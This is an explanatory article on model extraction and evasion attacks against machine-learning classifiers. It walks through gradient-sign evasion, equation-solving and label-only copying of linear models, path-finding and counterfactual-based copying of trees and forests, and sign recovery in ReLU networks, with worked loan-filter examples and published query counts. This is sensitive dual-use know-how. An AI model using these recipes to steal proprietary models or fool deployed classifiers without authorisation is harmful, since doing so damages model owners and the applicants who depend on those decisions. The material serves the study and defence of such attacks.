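# Model Extraction and Evasion Robustness: Do Simple and Complex Models Trade One for the Other?

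## What are extraction and evasion, and what trade-off is claimed between them?

Model extraction and evasion are two attacks on a trained machine-learning model. In an extraction attack, the attacker sends the model inputs, collects its answers and uses them to build a copy. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, usually only slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies extraction as a privacy attack, because it reveals details the owner wants to keep private, and evasion as an integrity attack, because it makes the system return wrong answers.

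A common claim links both attacks to the model's complexity. On this view, simple models are easy to copy but behave predictably when somebody tries to fool them. Complex models are harder to copy, and their opacity gives them some protection. One small example can introduce most of the terms needed to test this claim.

### A loan filter

Take a bank that screens loan applications with a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input here is three numbers about the applicant (the features), and the classes are "approve" and "refuse". Suppose the model computes

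score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job − 40

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and approves whenever the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 15 and two years in the job scores 50 − 30 + 6 − 40 = −14, so the bank refuses the loan. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to the other. In this invented example it is a flat plane running through the three-dimensional space of possible applications.

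The bank can put the model behind a prediction service, where brokers submit applications and get answers back. A query is one input sent to the model together with the answer it returns. The brokers have black-box access, meaning they never see the weights 1, −2 and 3. The service may return a hard label, which is the class alone, or confidence scores, which give a number (usually a probability) for each class. Lenders often owe the applicant a reason as well. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, point out that US and European law requires explanations for such decisions, and that a truthful explanation discloses more than a label. If the bank explains that it refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 dollars, a broker learns the answer for every applicant below that income.

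The formula above is a linear model. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so its boundary is always flat.

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of threshold tests. For example, it might check whether debt is above 20 and, if so, whether income is above 60. The tests end at a leaf, and the tree assigns the class attached to that leaf. Its boundary consists of flat pieces, each at a right angle to one feature's axis.

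A tree ensemble combines many trees, by majority vote in a random forest or by adding their outputs in boosted trees. The combined output is a step function with far more steps than a single tree's, and it stays constant between steps.

A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer applies a linear operation with learned weights and then a fixed non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Stacking layers lets the decision boundary bend in many places.

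These four families are hard to rank from simple to complex because "simple" may refer to the number of parameters, the shape of the boundary or whether a human can follow the model. A linear spam filter may have a weight for each of 50,000 words, while a small neural network may have only a few hundred parameters. A person can follow a tree with ten leaves but not a forest of 500 trees, even though each test in the forest is as easy to read as those in the tree. Claims about simple models sometimes switch between these senses of the word.

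### Copying the filter

The extraction attacker sends chosen inputs to the target model, records the answers, and trains or computes a surrogate model that reproduces those answers. The surrogate need not have the target's architecture. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs that includes an extraction test, says that more sophisticated attackers choose each new query where the current surrogate is uncertain, which reduces the number of queries needed.

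What counts as success depends on why the attacker wants the copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job without the cost of developing it. An attacker on reconnaissance wants to study the target in order to attack it later, and for that purpose the target's mistakes matter as much as its correct answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, list three common measures: task accuracy, fidelity and transferability, which is how often an input altered to fool the copy also fools the target. Task accuracy and fidelity are simple proportions. Write f for the target, f̂ for the copy, and take N test inputs xᵢ with true classes yᵢ:

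task accuracy = (number of inputs with f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs with f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

Suppose the bank knows the repayment records of 100 past applicants, and its model classifies 80 of them correctly. Copy A also classifies 80 correctly, but its 20 errors are on different people. With two classes, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens for 40 applicants. Copy A therefore matches the target's accuracy of 80%, but its fidelity is only 60%. Copy B agrees with the target on 96 applicants and is wrong about the other four, whom the target classified correctly, so its accuracy is 76% and its fidelity is 96%. The thief should prefer A, while the attacker on reconnaissance should prefer B.

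High accuracy also limits how low fidelity can be. The target and the copy can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if each is right 98% of the time, fidelity on the same inputs is at least 96%. Low fidelity mostly accompanies high accuracy on hard tasks, or on inputs unlike those in the test set. Jagielski and colleagues note that someone planning an evasion attack cares about agreement on altered inputs, where a copy that closely matches the target on ordinary applications may do much worse.

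Functional equivalence is the strictest form of fidelity. It requires f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that no real applicant would produce. The two models can still have different parameters. A filter that computes 2 × income − 4 × debt + 6 × years − 80 approves the same people as the bank's, so no number of hard labels could distinguish the two.

Published attacks are hard to compare on these measures. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and criticized many works in the field for reporting too few of the relevant measures. Readers learn little from a claim that someone "stole" a model unless it includes a goal and a test distribution.

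### Fooling the filter

Evasion is older than the current interest in neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes spammers who misspelled words that filters associate with spam and added words that usually occur in legitimate mail. The message still had to be readable to sell anything. More generally, a change counts as evasion only if it leaves the true answer the same. For example, a loan applicant who moves a debt to a cousin for a week is evading the model, because they are no more likely to repay, while one who pays off the debt and becomes a good risk is not.

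The attacker works within a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed. The size of a change is usually measured in one of three ways: the largest change to any single feature (L∞), the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2), or the number of features changed (L0). The refused applicant above needs to gain more than 14 points. Here are two ways to gain 15, treating a one-unit change in any feature as the same size.

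| Change to income, debt, years | Largest single change | Euclidean length | Features changed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, +5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| +2.5, −2.5, +2.5 | 2.5 | 4.33 | 3 | +1 |

An attacker who can change only one feature has to use the first change, while one who can change every feature, but none by more than 3 units, has to use the second. Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the distance, so *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), which compared several model families, measured evasion under all three distances and a fourth, the sum of the absolute changes (L1). An input's margin is the smallest change, in the chosen distance, that moves it across the boundary.

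Attackers can find such changes without guessing by using the loss, a number used in training that is large when the model's output is far from the correct class. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an evasion attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases, so it shows the attacker which way to change each feature. In the loan filter, with "refuse" as the correct class, a standard loss rises with the score, so the gradient is a positive multiple of the weights (1, −2, 3). The attacker therefore raises income and years and lowers debt.

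For a small change, the rise in the loss is roughly each feature's rate times the change to that feature, summed over the features. If the budget caps the largest single change at ε, that sum is greatest when every feature moves by the full ε in its favourable direction. This is the one-step attack known as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, y the correct class, ∇ₓL the input gradient, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Setting ε = 2.5 gives the second row of the table. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the best small step follows the gradient itself. An attacker who can change only one feature picks the one with the steepest gradient, which gives the first row.

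The calculation assumes that the gradient at the starting point still holds at the end of the step. On a curved model it may not. More years in the job might help up to ten and hurt after that, and a long single step would overshoot. Iterated attacks therefore take many short steps of size α and compute the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the input back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the budget, hence the name projected gradient descent. Other attacks instead search for the smallest change to the input that alters its predicted class.

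### What the attacker sees

Biggio and Roli break an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. White-box access covers at least the architecture and the parameters. For an attacker with less access, the amount of information in each of the model's answers matters most.

| The attacker sees | To copy the model | To fool the model |
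|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Nothing is left to extract | Compute the input gradient directly |
| Confidence scores | Fit a surrogate to the numbers | Estimate the gradient from differences between answers |
| Hard labels | Fit a surrogate to the classes alone | Search for the boundary by trial |
| No answers | Extraction by query cannot start | Attack another model and hope for transfer |

The row for confidence scores covers four kinds of service that Jagielski and colleagues treat separately: those that return only the top class's score, the top few scores, all the scores, or the logits, which are the raw numbers from which a network computes its probabilities.

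An attacker can estimate a gradient from scores by hand. If the bank's service returned the raw score, an attacker could submit the refused application, then submit it again with income raised by one unit, and see the score go from −14 to −13, so the slope for income is 1. Two more queries would give slopes of −2 for debt and 3 for years. For a linear model, these four scores are also enough to copy the model, so extraction and evasion are nearly the same attack here. If the service returned only hard labels, the original application and the one with higher income would both come back as "refuse", and the attacker would learn almost nothing by comparing them. Decision-based attacks instead start from an input that already gets the desired class and move along the boundary towards the original, checking the label as they go.

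An attacker who gets no answers from the target model must rely on transfer, in which an adversarial input made for one model also works against another. Such an attacker usually still knows something about the target. For example, anyone who attacks a loan filter knows that it screens loan applications and can guess that income is one of its inputs.

### Three propositions

The claimed trade-off contains three statements, any of which could be true without the others.

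1. Simple models cost fewer queries to copy than complex ones.
2. Simple models behave more predictably than complex ones under gradient attacks.
3. Complexity or secrecy protects a model.

The claim that simple models are easier to copy is common. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* states that hundreds of queries may be enough to extract a nearly linear model, while a highly non-linear one generally requires many more queries, better-chosen queries, or richer answers. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey of attacks on privacy, holds that solving equations for the parameters works only on simple models with few parameters. According to Zhong and colleagues, companies may avoid interpretable models for fear that someone will extract them, so the belief could have commercial consequences. A fair test of the claim has to hold the attacker's goal and the type of answer fixed. Comparing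 the number of queries needed for a functionally equivalent copy of a linear model with the number needed for a roughly accurate copy of a neural network would not show which kind of model is easier to copy.

Linear classifiers are predictable under attack because the gradient of their score is the same for every input, as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), an early study of gradient attacks, notes. One calculation therefore covers every applicant, and it predicts the effect of any change on the score exactly. An attacker can use it to see which way to change an application, and the bank can use it to work out how far any applicant is from approval.

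Being predictable does not make the filter robust. A model is robust when inputs lie far from its decision boundary, and a linear model could be predictable while placing every applicant very close to that boundary. A model can also resist gradient attacks without being robust. For example, a decision tree with a single test might refuse anyone with a debt of $20,000 or more, including an applicant who owes $20,010. The output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack fails, yet paying off $20 changes the decision. This is gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to an attacker but small changes that fool the model still exist. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses "obscurity" for the general condition in which a model has many adversarial inputs that a particular attacker fails to find.

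A model may also need complexity to be robust. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe a paradox in which the complex output surfaces of learned models make evasion hard to prevent, but a model without the capacity to produce such surfaces cannot learn to resist it.

The statement about protection uses "or" to join two different things, complexity and secrecy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues for interpretable models, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for a human to understand from those that are proprietary. It cites COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, as a model that appears to be secret but not complicated. A neural network with published weights is the opposite case, because anyone can download the parameters but hardly anyone can say what they do.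 An attacker who has the weights can still compute gradients, so any protection that complexity offers is different from the protection that secrecy offers.

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, invokes Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a game-theoretic analysis, argues instead that disclosure can make the defender less secure. Complexity also has a drawback for the defender. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review of neural-network security, warns that if a model is too complex to inspect, its owner can detect an attack essentially only from the model's incorrect behaviour, and recommends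 the least complex model that solves the problem well enough.

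## How are linear models and decision trees copied?

Attackers can recover exact copies of both linear models and decision trees, but by different methods. A linear model's score changes smoothly with the input, so each score gives the attacker some information about the weights. With a tree, the attacker has to find the inputs where the output jumps, because it stays constant between jumps.

### Solving for the weights

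Logistic regression is a linear model that returns a probability. From d features it computes the score w·x + b, where w is the list of d weights and b is a constant (the −40 in the loan filter). It then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, which marks the decision boundary. Because p always rises with the score, anyone who sees p can work backwards:

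w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

The attacker is then in the same position as with the loan filter, where four raw scores were enough to copy the model. Each answer gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and b), so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

Take a target model with three features, w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends four inputs:

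| Input | Probability returned | Score | Parameter recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.27 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.73 | 1 | w₁ = 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.12 | −2 | w₂ = −2 + 1 = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.38 | −0.5 | w₃ = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |

The table shows rounded probabilities next to exact scores. An attacker with only the rounded values would get weights of 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51, which is still a very close copy.

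Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported the founding experiments on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They first trained two-class logistic regressions on public data sets and copied each one with d + 1 queries, 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with their targets on every tested input, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. No query depends on an earlier answer, so an attacker can send them all in one batch. The number of queries also doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so copying a model trained on millions of records still takes d + 1.

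They then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying a model that predicts income took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. For the income model, Amazon's service split each numeric feature into bins and learned a separate weight for each bin, so the attackers also had to find the edges of the bins. They changed one feature at a time and watched for a jump in the output. Both copies matched their targets on all tested inputs.

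Rounding the scores gives little protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

### Copying from labels alone

If the service in the three-feature example returned only hard labels, the four queries above would be labeled negative, positive, negative and negative, which is too little information to solve for the weights. The attacker instead looks for points where the label changes.

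Along the first axis, the inputs are (t, 0, 0) and the score is 2t − 1, so the label changes at t = 0.5. Along the second, the score is −t − 1 and the label changes at t = −1. Along the third, the score is 0.5t − 1 and the label changes at t = 2. In general, the label changes on axis i at tᵢ = −b/wᵢ, so wᵢ = −b/tᵢ. The values 0.5, −1 and 2 therefore give weights in the proportions 2 : −1 : 0.5, and the negative label at the origin shows that b is negative. The overall scale remains unknown but doesn't affect the labels.

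To find a crossing, the attacker starts with two points on the axis that have different labels, say the points at 0 and 4, and queries the midpoint. The crossing must lie in the half whose ends still have different labels. Each query halves the interval, so 12 queries locate the crossing to within 0.001 (4/2¹² is just under 0.001). The example takes 41 queries in total, with one at the origin, four to find a far point with the opposite label on each axis (the second axis needs a try in both directions), and 36 for the three bisections. With confidence scores, the attacker needed four.

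Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, generalized this line search while studying how spammers might probe a filter. Their method starts from one positive and one negative example, because searching from the origin fails if the boundary passes through it and every crossing is at zero. The attacker changes the positive example's features one at a time to match the negative example until the label flips, which shows that the last feature changed has a non-zero weight. The attacker then bisects along that feature to find a point almost on the boundary, and moves one unit back along it into the negative side. The score is now below the boundary by the size of that feature's weight, so the distance any other feature must move to close this gap gives its weight relative to the first.

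In the example, suppose changing the first feature flips the label. The boundary lies at (0.5, 0, 0), and one step back leads to (−0.5, 0, 0), where the score is −2. To bring the score to zero, the second feature must change by −2 or the third by +4. Their weights are therefore −1/2 and 1/4 of the first feature's weight, the same proportions as before.

With this method, the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so a tenfold improvement in precision takes three or four more queries for each feature. The number also grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the weights, because the value of a feature with a tiny weight has to change a lot before the label changes.

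All of this assumes that the attacker can vary a feature continuously. Many spam filters only record whether a word is present, and Lowd and Meek proved that even a linear model of this kind can be very hard to copy exactly. Suppose a linear filter gives whole-number weights to a set of words and a weight of 0.5 to one extra word, and blocks any message whose total exceeds a whole number T. The extra word matters only in a message whose other weights add up to exactly T. A functionally equivalent copy has to treat that word correctly, but finding such a message means solving the subset-sum problem, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case. The proof concerns the worst possible weights, though, and a copy that ignored the extra word might be wrong about very few messages.

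Lowd and Meek also showed that a spammer can evade a filter without copying the whole model. They trained two linear classifiers, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 yes/no features. They then searched for a way to disguise a given spam message with few changes. When the search used 1,000 common English words, it took a median of about 25,000 queries against the naive Bayes filter and 10,000 against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights, which meant that fewer changes were enough to get a message through. These medians leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search never found a single word that changed the label.

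Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs to copy a model when its scores are hidden. On their two-class logistic regressions, Lowd and Meek's search needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as equation solving. They also tried retraining a surrogate on the labels, sending each new round of queries where the surrogate was least certain. This reached a fidelity above 99% with 827 queries on average. It worked about as well when the attacker could submit only categories, which rules out a line search because that needs continuous inputs. For approximate copies, the hardness result had little practical effect on the models they tried.

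### More classes, kernels and a small network

A linear classifier with c classes and d features has a separate set of weights for each class, which makes c(d + 1) parameters. The handwritten digits have 64 features and ten classes, so the model has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, the same as the number of queries in the Amazon attack. Each answer contains c probabilities, but every probability depends on the weights of all the classes, so the equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to solve them numerically, by adjusting a surrogate until its probabilities match the recorded answers. With a standard penalty on large weights, this problem has a single best solution, and the solver cannot get stuck at a worse one.

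Copying a model with more than two classes takes far more queries when the model returns only labels. Lowd and Meek's search works only for two classes, and retraining took 100 queries per parameter to push fidelity above 99.9%. The digits model therefore required 65,000 queries instead of 650.

The same equation-solving approach extends to a neural network, and one pair of experiments by Tramèr and colleagues makes a fair comparison possible. They trained a five-class linear model and a network with one hidden layer of 20 units on the same data, with both returning confidence scores. The linear model had 530 parameters, and 530 queries gave a copy that agreed with it on every tested input. The network had 2,225 parameters, and the results depended on the query budget:

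| Queries to the network | Queries per parameter | Fidelity on test data | Fidelity on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

At the largest budget, copying the network took 21 times as many queries as copying the linear model, and the copy was still not perfect. A factor of about four comes from the network having more parameters, and the remaining factor of five from needing more queries per parameter, since the solver can converge on weights that fit fairly well but are wrong. Copying a network exactly requires a different method.

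A curved boundary does little by itself to prevent copying. Kernel logistic regression classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples, which makes its boundary non-linear and means an attacker must also solve for those examples. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that stored 20 images of digits by solving 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. The solution contained images that resembled the stored ones, so the attack also leaked training data. Support vector machines with a similar kernel return only labels, but retraining copied them with over 99% fidelity from 2,050 queries on average. With the same number of queries, they were harder to copy than linear models.

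### Following the paths of a tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees because the output does not vary continuously with the input. Every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same class and the same confidence score, which the service calculates from the training examples in that leaf. An attacker therefore can't work out the tree's thresholds from the scores of inputs that all reach the same leaf.

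That number does help to identify the leaf, however, and the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues depends on this. Take the small tree from the loan example, which checks whether debt is above 20 and, if so, whether income is above 60. Suppose it has these three leaves, with invented scores:

- debt up to 20: approve, 0.91
- debt above 20, income up to 60: refuse, 0.83
- debt above 20, income above 60: approve, 0.74

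The attacker starts with an income of 50 and a debt of 30, and gets "refuse, 0.83". Keeping income at 50, the attacker tries the ends of the range for debt, 0 and 100. A debt of 0 returns "approve, 0.91", which is a different leaf, so there must be a threshold in between. Bisection finds it at 20, to within 0.001, in about 17 queries. Next the attacker keeps debt at 30 and varies income from 0 to 200. An income of 200 returns "approve, 0.74", and another bisection finds the threshold at 60. The attacker now has the complete rule for the first leaf and inputs that reach the other two. The attacker repeats the procedure from each of those inputs until no new leaves turn up.

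The scores distinguish the two leaves that both approve. If two leaves share both a class and a score, the attacker can mistake them for one and miss the split between them. BigML, a prediction service that hosted trees, accepted incomplete queries, which made this problem easier to get around. If a feature was blank, the service stopped at the first test that needed it and returned the output stored at that point. An attacker could send a blank query to get the root's output, fill in one feature at a time to find out which one the root tests, and then work down the tree layer by layer.

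Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on trees that BigML's users had made public. Four of their eight trees show the range (fidelity is on test data):

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf outputs | Complete queries only | Incomplete queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 queries, 100% | 1,150 queries, 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 queries, 92.45% | 4,013 queries, 100% |
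| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 queries, 87.20% | 21,808 queries, 99.70% |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 queries, 100% | 29,609 queries, 100% |

They also attacked BigML's online service. Copying the German Credit tree, which rates loan applicants, took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, and copying the Steak Survey tree took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes.

For a tree with L leaves and d numeric features, each with range R and searched to precision ε, the number of queries path-finding needs in the worst case grows in proportion to L² · d · log₂(R/ε). The attacker checks every feature from every leaf, and a single feature can have almost as many thresholds as the tree has leaves. Many of these queries are redundant because the attacker finds the same threshold again from each leaf that borders it.

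Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees that return only labels. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) ran path-finding on ten newly trained trees, using neither confidence scores nor incomplete queries. Its best fidelity on the seven two-class trees ranged from 54% to 89%. With only two possible labels, many leaves return the same one, so the attack misses splits. Trees that predict a number should be easier to copy, since nearly every leaf has its own value. Path-finding copied one of these exactly, a tree with 158 leaves and 25 features, in 28,088 queries. It could not finish another, trained on CT scan data, within the one-hour limit. That tree had 235 leaves and 144 features, and the formula above gives it a worst-case number of queries about 13 times the first tree's.

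Those failures reflect the limits of path-finding more than the difficulty of copying trees. Sander and colleagues copied all ten trees exactly, including the CT tree in 20,632 queries, by also observing through the processor whether each test sent the input left or right. This is not a black-box attack, because the attacker must control the machine that runs the model. Once the branches were visible, the number of queries no longer grew with the square of the number of leaves.

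### Explanations that point to the boundary

An attacker may get similar help from the service's own counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the model to give another answer, for example "we would have approved this loan if your debt had been 20". The optimal counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different class, so it lies at the decision boundary.

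For a linear model, one such answer can be enough. If the service uses Euclidean distance, the line from an input to its nearest boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary and so parallel to the weight vector. In the three-feature example, the nearest boundary point to the origin is about (0.381, −0.190, 0.095). These coordinates are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 0.5, which gives the attacker the relative weights. Because the boundary passes through that point, the attacker can also work out the rest of the model, except for its irrelevant scale. Services may return less convenient points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes new upper bounds on the queries needed to recover linear classifiers from counterfactuals, and notes that "robust" counterfactuals require additional prediction queries.

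Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use the same kind of answer to attack trees. The attacker queries the centre of the input space and asks for the nearest counterfactual. The feature that differs between the two inputs reveals a threshold without bisection. The attacker splits the space at that threshold and repeats the process in each part, asking only for counterfactuals inside it. If a part contains none, every input there has the same class and the attacker can stop searching it.

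On the loan tree this takes five queries. The first is at the centre, with an income of 100 and a debt of 50. The tree approves it, and the nearest refusal has an income of 60. The second query shows no refusals above 60, so that region needs no more queries. The third is at the centre of the region below 60, with an income of 30 and a debt of 50. The tree refuses it, and the nearest approval has a debt of 20. Two more queries confirm that the decision is constant on each side of that debt threshold. Path-finding needed about 17 queries to find the debt threshold once.

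Khouna and colleagues give bounds for this attack in terms of the thresholds. Let sᵢ be the number of different thresholds on feature i, and n their total. They put the minimum at 2n + 1 queries even for somebody who already knows the tree and only wants to verify it. In the worst case, their formula for the attack simplifies to

2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (s_d + 1) − 1

The product is the number of boxes in the grid that the thresholds would form if each one ran across the whole input space. Ten thresholds on a single feature take 21 queries. With five on one feature and five on another, the worst case is 71, and with one on each of ten features, it is 2,047. Khouna and colleagues proved that no other method that divides the space in this way can guarantee a better result.

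Their experiments were much more favourable than the worst case. The attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, although the gap narrowed for large trees on the two data sets with the most features. It also worked on random forests, which Tramèr and colleagues had suspected would be more resistant, without testing any. Khouna and colleagues trained forests on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, and made functionally equivalent copies:

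| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Fewer than 150 queries were enough to copy a forest with thousands of nodes because many of its trees repeat the same thresholds, and the attack only has to recover the combined function. The data set also made copying easier than many would, because it has only five features, and three of them are yes/no questions that allow one threshold each. This limits how complicated the forest's boundary can be, however many trees it has. The attack also makes the generous assumption that the service always returns the optimal counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region. In the experiments, an optimisation program acted as the service.

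### Where "simple" stops meaning "cheap to copy"

The formulas for the different attacks depend on different things:

| Target model and answers | Queries for a copy |
|---|---|
| Linear, two classes, confidence scores | d + 1 |
| Linear, c classes, confidence scores | About c(d + 1) |
| Linear, two classes, hard labels, continuous features | About d × log₂(range / precision) |
| Tree, a distinct output for each leaf | At worst in proportion to L² × d × log₂(range / precision) |
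| Tree, optimal counterfactuals | From 2n + 1 up to 2 × (number of grid boxes) − 1 |

In the Tramèr experiments, the linear model took fewer queries to copy than the small network when the data and type of answer were the same, which fits the common claim that simpler models are easier to copy. The claim holds less reliably across model families. People regard both logistic regressions and small decision trees as simple, but copying the 26-leaf German Credit tree took 1,150 queries. Copying a logistic regression on the same data, which has 19 features in Khouna and colleagues' version, would take 20.

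Linear models can also be large. Tramèr and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 412,160 unknown parameters that recognised 40 people from photographs of 92 by 112 pixels. They used 41,216 queries and ten hours of computation to get a close approximation, whose probabilities differed from the original's by around 0.001. They used nearly four times as many queries as for the small network, even though the photograph classifier has no hidden layer and only flat boundaries.

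Being easy to read does not guarantee that a tree can be copied with few queries, either. Khouna and colleagues constructed a worst case, a tree with a single long branch in which each test either ends in a leaf or leads to the next test. With ten features and one test on each, the tree has only 11 leaves. Their attack could need 2,047 queries to copy it, about 16 times as many as it needed for the forest of 100 trees.

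## Can a neural network be copied exactly?

Attackers can copy a small ReLU network almost perfectly if it accepts arbitrary inputs, though this usually takes far more queries than copying a linear model. In the Tramèr experiments, surrogates fitted to the network's scores had small errors. The exact attacks instead exploit the fact that a ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at bends.

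### Finding a neuron from a bend

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and a single hidden layer of two neurons. It returns the score

f = 1 + 3 · max(0, x + 2y − 4) − 2 · max(0, 3x − y − 3)

Each "max" is a ReLU. A neuron is on when the expression inside its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The neurons switch at the lines x + 2y = 4 and 3x − y = 3, which divide the input space into four regions. No neuron switches within a region, so f is a linear function of x and y there.

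Suppose the attacker sees the score but not the formula, keeps y at 0 and raises x from 0. The score stays at 1 until x = 1, falls by 6 per unit until x = 4, and then falls by 3 per unit. The slope changes at (1, 0) and (4, 0) because a neuron switches at each point. The attacker can find the first bend without trying every value of x, by using the score and slope at x = 0 and x = 3 to work out two straight lines, which meet at x = 1.

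At a bend X, the attacker takes a small step of size ε in some direction Δ, takes the same step backwards, and compares the scores. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, give the formula behind this test:

(f(X + εΔ) + f(X − εΔ) − 2f(X)) / ε = g · |w · Δ|

Here w is the list of weights of the neuron that switches at X, and g is a constant that depends on the layers after it. Away from any bend the two steps cancel and the result is zero. At (1, 0) in the example, three directions give:

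| Direction of the step | Result |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −6 |
| (0, 1) | −2 |
| (1, 1) | −4 |

The first two results show that the weight on x is three times the weight on y in absolute value. If the weights had the same sign, the diagonal step would have given −8, so they must have opposite signs. The weights are therefore a multiple of (3, −1). Because the neuron switches at (1, 0), its constant is the same multiple of −3.

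### Which side is on

The attacker now knows the line where the neuron switches on or off, but not which side is on. Weights of (−3, 1) and a constant of 3 give the same line with the two sides swapped. The bend is the same either way, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ by z, which is linear and so adds no bend.

To determine the sign, the attacker can look for a step that changes only this neuron. For the other neuron, which switches at (4, 0), a step of (0.1, 0.3) works because it leaves 3x − y unchanged. Stepping forwards from (4, 0) raises the score from −17 to −14.9, while stepping backwards leaves it at −17 because the neuron is off and its ReLU outputs zero.

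In deeper layers, an attacker can rarely find a step that changes one neuron without changing others in the same layer. Trying every combination of signs instead would mean testing 2²⁵⁶ combinations for a layer of 256 neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a way around this at the Eurocrypt conference in 2024. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method steps in the direction that changes the target neuron most and accepts small changes in the others. The final scores usually change more on the side of the bend where the target neuron is on. A single test can mislead, so the attacker repeats it at many bends and takes the majority result. The method takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Canales-Martínez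 and colleagues demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.25 million parameters, using an earlier method to recover the weights up to sign.

### Peeling off a layer

Once the attacker has every weight and sign in the first layer, they can compute what the second layer receives for any input. The surface on which a second-layer neuron switches bends in the original input space wherever a first-layer neuron switches, but it is flat in the space of first-layer outputs. The attacker can therefore treat the second layer like the first and repeat the procedure until only the linear output layer is left.

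At any given bend, the ReLUs have set roughly half of the previous layer's outputs to zero, so the attacker can't learn the weights attached to those outputs from that bend. The attacker has to combine several bends of the same neuron to recover all its weights.

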